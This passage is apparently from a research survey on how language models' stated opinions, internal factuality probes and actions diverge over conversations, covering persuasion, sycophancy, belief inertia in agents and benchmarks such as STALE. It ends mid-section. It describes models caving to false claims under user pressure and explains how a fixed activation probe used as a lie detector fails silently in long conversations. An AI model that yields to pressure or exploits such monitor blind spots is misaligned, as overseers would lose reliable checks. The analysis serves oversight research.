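The researchers measured opinions by having the model choose between two statements or give a number from 0 to 100, and measured behaviour by having it act. In the immigration example, the model works at a border checkpoint with tools to list applicants, inspect their documents, and approve or deny entry. It denies entry to a French business traveller who has no documents, and a second model classifies this as support for stricter immigration controls. In the example for the moral dilemmas, the model has no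 tools and describes what it would do, as a city official, about a street performance that lacks some permits.

These decisions are rough measures of a stance. An officer who favours open borders would probably still turn away a traveller without documents, because that is the officer's job. In the street performance example, the model allowed the show with a noise limit, an early finish and monitors, and the judging model had to label this compromise either "allow" or "forbid". Slightly stricter conditions could have changed the label without the model's view changing.

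### Opinions and actions moved by different amounts

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the second opinion or decision differed from the first. The persuasion columns show results for the information technique.

| Model | Debate: opinion | Debate: behaviour | Persuasion: opinion | Persuasion: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
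| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 |

GPT-5 changed its opinion more often than its behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the opposite. With elite cues, Claude changed its opinion in 15.1% of cases and its behaviour in 43.9%.

The paper's abstract stresses that the changes in behaviour "align" with the changes in stated beliefs, but its results section says that the two "are misaligned" and then calls the misalignment partial.

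Geng and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from two to ten, using GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet with the information and empathy techniques. Stated opinions changed in the first rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing up to round ten. Behaviour seems to lag behind opinions, but the experiment stopped at ten rounds, so we don't know whether GPT-5's behaviour would have caught up.

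A threshold for acting, as in the server example, could also produce this pattern. Suppose a model agrees with a proposal when its number is above 50 on the scale from 0 to 100, but acts on it only above 70. An argument that moves it from 40 to 60 changes its opinion but not its action. An argument that moves it from 80 to 60 stops it from acting, though it still agrees. Testing this explanation would require the number and the action for each question.

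The technique used affected opinions but had no detectable effect on behaviour. Across the debates and all five techniques, the share of opinions that changed ranged from 15% to 73% in GPT-5 and Claude, while the share of decisions that changed stayed between 37% and 44%. The decisions may therefore have depended less on whether the argument succeeded than on another feature of the conversation, such as its length.

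Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues tested whether a conversation can change later actions without changing an opinion (*Persuasion Propagation*, 2026). They tried to persuade an agent built on GPT-4.1 nano about a political or social question, then gave it an unrelated task. On web research, the agent took 56% longer after persuasion than after a neutral conversation with the same number of turns. Its behaviour changed about as much when the persuasion had failed as when it had succeeded.

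But the neutral conversation had a larger effect than the persuasion. The agent spent 83 seconds on web research with no prior conversation, 61 after the neutral one and 96 after persuasion. The corresponding times for coding were 21, 51 and 25 seconds. Almost any earlier text seems able to change this small model's behaviour, so a change after a debate needn't come from a change of opinion.

Related opinions can also shift in opposite directions during a conversation. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), as a user expressed growing scepticism about climate science over five turns, a Llama model's support for established facts weakened while its rejection of climate myths became firmer. Single-message tests had made some models look more stable than they were.

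### Why totals can hide what changed

A model can change its opinions and its behaviour at similar rates without changing both on the same questions. In the debates, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its opinions and 40.6% of its decisions. Both could have changed on none of the questions, since the two figures add up to less than 100%, or on as many as 40.6%, if every changed decision came with a changed opinion. If the two were unrelated, both would change on about 22% of questions (0.547 × 0.406).

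A model's stated opinion and its actions can both change on the same question and still disagree. For example, a model that says it supports a policy but acts against it could later say it opposes the policy but act in favor of it.

Geng and colleagues report results by model, technique and text, but not by question. The opinion percentages for the political texts match fractions with a denominator of 51, and the behaviour percentages mostly match fractions with a denominator of 39, so the two measures apparently covered different numbers of topics.

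Across the 14 texts, the correlation between the share of opinions that changed and the share of decisions that changed is 0.82 for Grok 4, 0.81 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.57 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first three models, the texts that changed opinions most therefore tended to change behaviour most too, though perhaps on different topics.

Gemini's changes in behaviour look mostly like chance. After each text, 23% to 33% of its decisions differed from the first time. The conservative texts changed about 30% of its decisions but moved the share of conservative decisions by only 2.5 percentage points, so the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. After the same texts, Grok 4 changed about 48% of its decisions and its share of conservative decisions moved by 39 points, so a common influence must have pushed it in one direction.

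The paper reports no control in which the model answers again with nothing in between, so it does not measure how often answers change by chance. If a model picks one of two options 80% of the time, two independent answers will differ in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Chance may especially affect the debates, because Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models disagree, and on many of these a model may favor one answer only slightly. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 nano changed its stance at least temporarily in 80% of trials that used no persuasion tactic.

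Chance has much less effect on stated political opinions. After researching five of the 14 texts, GPT-5 gave the same opinion as before on every topic. Random variation is very unlikely to have been the main reason Grok 4 changed its opinion on 51% of topics after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*.

### What more reading adds

Reading changed opinions more than research did in all six models tested. The table gives the percentages that changed.

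| Model | Reading: opinion | Reading: behaviour | Research: opinion | Research: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

Grok's figure of 23.3% for behaviour after reading is doubtful, because the paper's results for individual texts average 32.5%. The higher figure would mean that Grok's behaviour changed more than its opinions.

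Geng and colleagues suggest that research had less effect because the research agent collected short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, instead of whole texts. To test the effect of length, they had four models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive books. Reading more of the conservative books generally changed more opinions, while any change from the progressive books usually came early and further reading added little.

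The models' starting positions probably explain much of this difference. GPT-5 began on the conservative side of only about 22% of the topics, so a progressive book could move it left on at most that share, while a conservative book could move it right on the other 78%.

The researchers also tested which parts of a text caused the change. They used a similarity measure to find the sentences closest in meaning to each topic, then either hid those sentences or showed the model only those. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its opinions after conservative texts when the 200 closest sentences were hidden. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than what it says about a topic. However, the model also changed 77% of its opinions when it saw only the ten closest sentences. A book may repeat its message so often that either these sentences or the rest of the text are enough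 to change the model's opinions.

### Whether a changed answer lasts

A changed answer may be a reasonable response to evidence, an attempt to please the user or a statement that the model soon abandons. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested the second possibility with four newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took factual questions that the models could answer and added claims supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the user's claim about as often when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would see it. The models followed claims from apparently reliable sources, such as an expert or a lookup tool, more often than the user's claims.

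This suggests that models treat an opinion in the prompt as evidence and give it too much weight. It also makes low rates of change hard to interpret. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions corrected a wrong answer the model had given, so Opus 5 was also rejecting good corrections.

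*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) examines what happens after a model accepts a false answer. A user presses the false answer for up to four turns. As soon as the model adopts it, the researchers save the conversation and ask each follow-up question in a separate copy, so that the questions cannot influence one another.

Under pressure, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B adopted the false answer in 92.5% of cases and Llama 3.2 3B in 95.8%. When the researchers asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model was right every time and the Llama model only 8% of the time, though each faced a different set of questions. Testing the models only right after the pressure would have missed this difference.

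Llama's wrong answers depended heavily on the conversation history. In a controlled comparison of 46 saved conversations, it answered 16 correctly with the full history and 42 when the history held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. With the pressure removed but the model's original correct answer kept, it answered only 23 correctly. The final question included an instruction to disregard earlier claims, which may have led the model to discount its own correct answer too. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested, changing the history had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons.

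### A direction for factuality

Answers alone can't show whether a conversation has changed how a model represents a claim internally. Lampinen and colleagues therefore looked in the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, for a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers.

They began with yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. For each question, they supplied "Yes" as the model's answer in one run and "No" in another, and recorded the activations at that word. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each answer a score,

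φ = w · h + b,

where h is the vector of activations, w is the direction the regression has learned and b is a constant. A high score means that the answer looks factual. Because the method scores both answers, the reading doesn't depend on which one the model would have chosen.

The margin for a set of questions is the sum, over all of them, of

φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer).

If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 for the question about sound, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores become −1 and 2 after a conversation, it adds −3, and the probe now ranks the false answer above the true one. A conversation that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the margin, which is useful because one of the conversations pushed all answers towards the non-factual side.

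### The opposite-day control

The first direction the researchers found had a weakness. They told the model that it was "opposite day", so it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth, and added two examples. The margin became negative, even for basic science questions. The same happened with a direction for ethics, and with both directions in another model, Qwen3 14B.

While Gemma was playing the game, accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, though Gemma had presumably not come to believe that sound travels through a vacuum. The direction may have tracked the answer that suited the situation, which for ordinary questions is also the factual answer.

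Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the general questions, asking each one both with an empty prompt and after the opposite-day prompt. The labels stayed the same, so "No" counted as the factual answer to the question about sound in both cases. The regression then had to find a direction that still identifies the factual answer when instructions reverse the expected one. They used this direction for the main experiments.

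### Statements that change sides

The researchers then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. After several turns, the margin turned negative for questions about the subject of the conversation but stayed positive for general facts.

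The model's answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage that matched the answers the researchers counted as factual.

| Questions | Empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

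The chakras conversation also affected answers to questions outside its subject, such as whether the model is a language model. The consciousness questions are a weaker test because their correct answers are open to dispute. The researchers treat the claim that the model has no subjective experience as factual. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

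The reversal appeared as soon as the layers held a reliable factuality signal, about a third of the way through the network, and continued through the later layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* warns that results from a single layer can mislead, but this reversal did not depend on one layer. The consciousness conversation gave a similar result when it was repeated with replies Gemma had written itself. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

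### A change of role or a change of belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adjust to the role it is playing. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The factuality scores swung back and forth with each message as the model switched sides, which would not happen if its beliefs had changed lastingly.

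Stories had much less effect. After a user asked for science fiction about a civilisation inside the sun and the model wrote it, the margin for related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name changed the margin somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. The content of a text therefore matters less than whether the model appears to assert it as itself.

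This may also explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found so little change when a prompt made Llama 3.3 70B speak as Darwin or another historical figure. Darwin, like a character in a story, is clearly someone other than the assistant, while the conversations about consciousness and chakras present the claims as the assistant's own. The two studies also used different models and probes, so this explanation needs a direct test.

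A correction only partly reversed the shift in the representation. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions then rose, but not to its original level. The margin for general facts fell, although the model's answers about them hardly changed and accuracy stayed at 94.8%.

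### Probes trained outside the conversation

A simpler explanation of the reversal is that the probe stopped measuring factuality. It still ranked general facts correctly at the same point in the conversation, so it can't have failed completely, but it might measure what the current speaker would sincerely assert. A speaker who believes in chakras would still say that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so such a probe would reverse on chakras and hold steady on physics, as Lampinen and colleagues observed. The opposite-day control rules out only the possibility that the probe tracks explicit instructions to reverse answers.

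The result is also consistent with the model still having the information about what is true. That information might now lie along another direction, which a probe trained on activations from the conversation could find. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context changes the direction and size of the vectors that represent truth, by amounts that vary from layer to layer.

Either way, a fixed probe is unsafe as a lie detector in a long conversation. After the chakras conversation, a monitor that flags statements the probe scores as non-factual would tend to pass false claims about chakras and flag true ones, and a spot check on general facts would not reveal the problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also notes that activation probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

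The effect of a steering vector can also change over a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found one that made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation. In the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more likely, so a vector that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

Training a probe on examples from within conversations may help. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for a model's agreement at each turn and found that each direction was most similar to those from neighbouring turns. Its main analysis therefore uses one direction fitted to all turns together. But a probe trained on some contexts can fail in others, as the one trained on opposite day did.

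### Measuring all three in the same conversation

Geng and colleagues compared opinions with actions but left the activations to future work. Lampinen and colleagues compared activations with answers but gave the model no decisions to make. So when a model's actions change late, neither study shows whether its internal representations also changed late or had changed earlier.

A joint experiment could use the chakras conversation. After every turn, the researchers would save it and continue it in separate copies, as Dutta and colleagues did. In one copy, the model would answer whether chakra healing cures infections. In another, it would use a booking tool to choose between a healer and a doctor for a user with an infection. The researchers would take the activations for the probe from a third copy.

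If the answer and the margin reversed at turn two but the booking did not reverse until turn six, the action would have lagged behind both. If only the answer reversed, the model would probably have been going along with the conversation. The most worrying result would be for the margin and the booking to reverse while the answer stayed correct, because asking the model would not reveal the change. Geng writes for AIhub that an agent can say that its position has not changed while making different choices.

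Such a study would need questions with factual answers, since a factuality direction has no clear meaning for most moral dilemmas and political opinions. It would also need a model with accessible activations, which rules out GPT-5 but not GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek V3.1. A neutral conversation of the same length would show how much changes regardless of the subject, and repeated runs would show how much changes by chance.

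The three measurements would have to come from the same questions. Sturgeon and colleagues made one such comparison, between a statement's probe score and whether the model defended the statement when challenged. The model defended about 7% of statements whose score was one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, so a probe may reveal a general tendency but poorly predict what the model will do with a particular claim.

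## Agents that act against what they have observed

An agent working on a task gets new evidence after almost every action. Suppose it needs a knife, reads that there is one on the countertop, and then opens a drawer to look for one. Either it still believes the knife is missing despite the observation, or it can say where the knife is when asked but searches anyway. Restating the observation could help in the first case but not in the second, where the agent already has the information.

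### Belief inertia in household tasks

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied cases like the missed knife in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household where an agent follows instructions such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. They found that in most failed runs, the agent's reasoning at some point neglected what it had just observed.

To find out what the agent believed, they paused a run and added a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They call this probing, but it measures a stated conclusion and involves no trained classifier. They compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token, and subtracted the same comparison for the question without any history, to remove any lean caused by its wording:

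A = y × [(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no with the history) − (ℓ_yes − ℓ_no without it)].

Here ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the scores, and y is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. When A is positive, the agent leans towards the true answer.

The researchers collected 100 cases of neglect from two agents, one trained on expert examples and one trained further with reinforcement learning. They asked the question before the agent acted, after it acted but before it observed the result, and after it observed the result. A began near zero, fell well below zero after the action, and rose only slightly after the observation. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

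The agent's failure is that its belief changed so little after it saw the result, not that it expected the wrong result beforehand. A rise of 1 in A multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 2.7, so a rise from −3 to −2 would increase its probability from 5% to only 12%, assuming the wording favors neither answer. An observation that directly states the answer should raise that probability to nearly 100%.

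Wang and colleagues chose these cases because the agent neglected what it had observed, so the cases show how the failure works but not how common it is. The choice also makes a wrong answer at the last reading almost inevitable. In a separate check, the answer to the added question matched the agent's next thought 92% to 96% of the time, so an agent whose next thought neglects the observation will usually answer wrongly too. A more informative finding is that the wrong belief formed as soon as the agent had acted, before it saw any result.

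When the researchers kept only the last two turns, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia, so a long history does not fully explain why the agents neglected the observation. When the researchers added a description of the true state, A became positive and both agents completed more tasks, so the agents could act on the right information in at least some of these cases. But the description may have contained more than the neglected observation, so correcting that one belief may not account for all the extra successes.

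### Comparing the observation with an expectation

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU). Before planning its next action, the agent writes what it expected to happen, whether the observation confirms this, and a new summary of its situation. The agent then carries this summary forward instead of the full record of past observations.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without and with EVU in settings that were not part of training. VirtualHome is another household simulation, and ScienceWorld consists of school science experiments.

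| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert examples | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

Across all experiments, the average gain was 3.3 percentage points for prompted agents and 10.4 for trained ones. Some of the gains from prompting were tiny, such as DeepSeek's improvement on VirtualHome, which was one extra task out of 125.

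Extra writing does not explain EVU's gains. An agent told to reflect several times used more reasoning tokens than EVU (153 compared with 138) but completed fewer ALFWorld tasks (46.3% compared with 49.8%). A shorter history does not fully explain the gains either, because a method that only compresses the history scored 64.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 70.8% for EVU.

It is less clear whether EVU helps because the agent makes a prediction. The prompt already contains the observation when the agent writes what it expected to see, so the "estimate" is not a real forecast. Writing out the observation could be enough to produce the benefit, although a variant in which the agent repeated the observation before summarising its belief did less well than EVU.

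EVU also made A positive in the original cases of neglect, and A rose most after the agent wrote its new summary. By then the agent's own text usually contained the answer, so the added question mostly tested whether the agent could read it back. The rise in completed tasks is better evidence that EVU works.

### Splitting regret into two parts

Okcu and colleagues looked for actions that did not reflect a correct belief by estimating both the beliefs and the values of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, moving one square at a time. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. For comparison, they also made the model choose each move without reasoning.

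Three separate probes decoded the agent's beliefs about its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Combining their outputs gives a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the task.

They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's values from its choices. They assumed that each state s has a value g(s) and that the probability of moving to a state s′ is proportional to exp(g(s′)). They then fitted g to maximize the probability of the agent's actual moves.

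Let Q(a) be the expected value of the state that move a leads to, given the decoded belief. Let V be the expected value if the agent could learn the true state before choosing. Then

R = (highest Q of any move) − Q(chosen move),

I = V − (highest Q of any move).

R is the belief–action gap, and I is the value of perfect information, which the agent loses only because it is uncertain. Their sum is the total regret, V − Q(chosen move).

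Suppose the agent has two possible moves, and the decoded belief gives a 70% chance that it is on square A and a 30% chance that it is on square B.

| Move | Value if on A | Value if on B | Expected value Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |

If the agent moves right, R is 3.8 − 2.6 = 1.2. An agent that knew its square would move up from A and right from B, so V is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7, and I is 0.9. The total regret is 2.1. Moving up would reduce R to zero, because it is the best action given the agent's uncertain belief, but I would still be 0.9.

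These are the averages over all 3,194 decisions:

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning reduced the belief–action gap by 43%, although the decoded belief became less certain. The position probe also became less accurate. On states it was not trained on, it predicted the exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards.

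The model may not have become less sure of its position on the grid. The later probe used the last three tokens of the reasoning, where the model may have needed to represent only its chosen move. It could still look up its position from the prompt. Its answers to direct questions about the grid became slightly more certain around the point where it settled on a move, so the two measures of belief changed in opposite directions. A probe may also read information that the model never uses to choose its move.

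The inferred values are the weakest part of the analysis. They predicted only 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If the values are wrong, a sensible move can look like a gap between belief and action.

The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two sets may be on different scales. Doubling every value would double R. Dividing R by the total regret removes this problem, and R's share still fell from 69% to 46%. However, the values fitted the moves better after reasoning, which could itself make fewer moves look like mistakes.

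This experiment mainly tests how well the agent uses the information in front of it, and provides little evidence about how it revises old beliefs. At every step, the agent sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, but none of its earlier moves or observations, so it has no outdated observation to give up.

### When the action is settled

Okcu and colleagues also examined when the model decides on its move. In each of 1,276 decisions, they stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points and forced an immediate choice at each point. They counted the move as settled from the first point after which the model's preferred move never changed.

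In the median decision, the model's preference settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preference changed six times on average before settling, and the model then typically wrote about 520 more tokens. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could also find the point at which the text committed to the move, the preference had almost always settled before that point.

The point at which the preference settles can only be identified afterwards, because even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference still had a 9% chance of changing. The average probability of the eventual move rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

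Corrected beliefs explained few of the changes in the model's preferred move. For 46 decisions, the researchers repeatedly asked the model whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases, the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six answers stayed correct.

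But none of these questions is about the route. A model that traces a path to a dead end has good reason to change its move, even if its beliefs about the nearby walls, the key and the door stay the same. For most changes, the result rules out only the explanation that the model had corrected a mistake about its immediate surroundings.

The model's written reasoning strongly affected its move, even when the reasoning contradicted the grid. Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. The model gave the move from that other decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally chosen for the grid 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the reasoning produced the intended move in only 1% of cases.

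Adding one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct usually changed its preference too. It did so in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. By contrast, adding a steering vector to the activations produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector. An agent may therefore act against an observation because its own earlier text supports a different action. This could also explain why it helps to have an agent write a correct summary before it acts.

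### Games with known payoffs

Researchers do not need to infer values when the prompt states the payoffs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b play repeated games against an opponent that chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The prompt gave the payoffs and every past move, and the model had to reply with a single letter.

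The researchers used a probe to decode each model's belief about the opponent, then calculated the best reply given that belief. In about 95% of games, that reply would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

Part of this advantage may come from a calculation that the probe made and the model never did. The opponent's strategy is close to the frequency of its past moves, and a simple predictor trained directly on the history did almost as well as the probe. But the best replies to the models' stated beliefs also outperformed the moves they actually made, which is stronger evidence that the models failed to use information they had.

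Steering the models' activations towards a different belief about the opponent had only a limited effect on their choices, which moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the choices much more but did not consistently raise the payoffs.

The same study also found that, in games where the opponent was one of two known types, Llama's decoded belief changed by about the right amount in the early rounds but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and those required by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value. An agent in a long task can thus both update its belief too little after later observations and make poor use of that belief when it acts.

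### The knowing–doing gap

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested a model that writes out the calculation it is supposed to follow. Gemma 2 27B had 50 chances to press one of several buttons, each with an unknown average reward. The instructions told it to use the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives each button the value

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

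where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. The second term is larger for buttons with few presses. An untried button has an infinite value, so the algorithm tries each one before repeating any.

Schmied and colleagues counted the model as knowing what to do if its calculated values ranked the correct button first. They report that this happened in 87% of cases, but the figures in their breakdown add up to 90%. According to the breakdown, the model calculated correctly and pressed the correct button in only 22% of all cases. In another 58%, it calculated correctly but pressed the best button it had already tried. The researchers call this failure to act on its own knowledge the knowing–doing gap.

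Their definitions make this gap narrower than its name suggests. A press is "greedy" if the button has the highest value among those already tried, unless that value is also the highest overall, in which case the press is "optimal". The model can therefore make a greedy error only while some button is untried. The 58% measures a reluctance to try new buttons, including when the calculation favors doing so.

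The mistake can also occur in the written reasoning, before the action. The 2025 version of Schmied and colleagues' paper includes a response in which Gemma gives the untried buttons infinite values, then writes that the green button has the highest value and presses it. The action contradicts Gemma's calculation but matches the conclusion it wrote just before acting. The same may have happened when models bet against their stated forecasts.

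Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning, reinforcing reasoning that led to high rewards. Both models got higher rewards afterwards. With ten buttons, the 2B model increased the share it tried by 12 percentage points and became less likely to repeat the most frequent action in its history. Adding a bonus during training for trying new buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%.

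They conclude that training narrowed the knowing–doing gap, but the evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the untrained 27B model, whereas the training results show that smaller models explored more after training. Training on examples from the UCB algorithm brought performance close to the algorithm's, whether or not the examples included the calculations. A model can therefore learn to choose well without first writing down why.

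Reasoning can also help models act on what they know when using tools. For tasks that require an external tool, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measures the percentage of cases where a model judges the need for the tool correctly but acts wrongly, minus the percentage where it judges wrongly but acts correctly. The difference was 42.6 points for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and 2.0 points for the version that reasons first. A difference near zero can also mean that the two mismatches are equally common, so it doesn't show that they disappeared.

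### Noticing a problem and paying for it

Newer and larger models can also identify a problem and still respond badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, including demand, port congestion and the state of a shipping canal, affected costs. Every week, each model read noisy signs of these conditions, explained its reasoning and placed an order.

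The researchers compared each model with two automatic policies. A simple rule restocked to a fixed level and ignored the signs. A reference policy applied Bayes' rule to the same observations as the model and chose actions by simulating possible futures. The skill score is

(cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy),

so 0 means no better than the simple rule and 1 means as good as the reference policy. A separate model checked which problems each explanation named.

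| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 |

The two models that named problems fastest did worse than a rule with no step for detecting them. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at choosing actions, not at estimating the hidden conditions.

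That conclusion may be too strong, because naming a problem is an easy test. A model that listed all six conditions every week would find every problem without delay, and false alarms in calm weeks would not lower its score. A model can also name congestion correctly but misjudge how long it will last. The reference policy knew the true probabilities of problems starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words. Some of the extra cost may therefore come from inaccurate beliefs.

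Running out of stock is also a poor measure of inaction. All four models ran out more often in weeks when they had correctly named a problem (24% to 34%) than in weeks when they had missed one (11% to 19%), probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to handle.

The models also made opposite mistakes. During a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 on the way and sold about 20 a week. It also paid for air freight and fixed its shipping rate for four weeks, so its costs continued after the canal reopened. GPT-5.4 more often did too little. In 87% of the simulations with a spike in freight prices, it never fixed its rate, although it mentioned the spikes in its explanations.

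Claude ran out of stock during a long period of port congestion that it had correctly identified. It still ordered nothing, explaining that 104 units were already in transit, although the congestion was delaying them. This looks like a failure to act on a correct belief, and it is also a missing ripple effect, because the model accepted that the port was blocked but still counted the delayed units as stock that would soon arrive.

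## Assistants that remember outdated facts about their users

Unlike an agent in a simulated household, which sees the result of each action straight away, a personal assistant often has to connect remarks that a user made months apart, with dozens of unrelated conversations in between. Users seldom mention that something they said earlier is no longer true. Chao and colleagues built the STALE benchmark to test whether assistants notice such changes and whether their advice reflects them.

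### Implicit conflict

In the benchmark's main example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for advice about gear. Months later, the same user mentions breaking a leg at basketball and asks how to recover. The later message does not mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should now leave out the bike. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict, where new evidence makes an earlier belief false without any message denying or correcting it. The benchmark leaves out explicit conflicts, such as a user saying "I no longer cycle."

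In a same-attribute conflict (Type I in the benchmark), both messages are about the same thing, as when a user from Seattle mentions setting up utilities in Austin. In a propagated conflict (Type II), the new message is about something else but implies that the old belief is no longer true. For example, a broken leg is a fact about the user's health, but it also changes how the user can travel. Knowledge edits have similar ripple effects, but here the assistant must also notice that a passing remark has changed something.

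Language models wrote the benchmark's scenarios, 200 of each type, and people reviewed them. Each scenario places the two relevant conversations among 48 others, about 150,000 tokens in all. The researchers filtered the other conversations so that none bears on the change. Some changes, such as a leg injury, are temporary, so they also checked that the new fact should still hold on the date of the questions.

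Some of the conflicts are ambiguous. In one propagated example, a user who had grown used to the pace of life in Portland later reports finding a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. Chao and colleagues count this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on a long visit to Arizona. The grading partly allows for this because an answer to the direct question passes if it recognises that the old fact may no longer hold.

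### Three questions about one change

The researchers ask three questions about each scenario, in separate runs so that one answer can't influence another. These are the questions for a version of the cyclist's case.

| Question | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still commute to the office by bike? | Recognises that this has probably changed |
| Outdated premise | Since the user enjoys their daily bike commute, which scenic route could they take tomorrow? | Challenges the assumption |
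| Open request | I have to be at the office tomorrow morning. What is the best way to get there? | Suggests something a person with a broken leg can do |

The direct question measures a stated conclusion. The open request is closer to an action, because the model answers with a recommendation that the user may follow. The table gives the percentage of good answers from four models that had the conversation history in the prompt.

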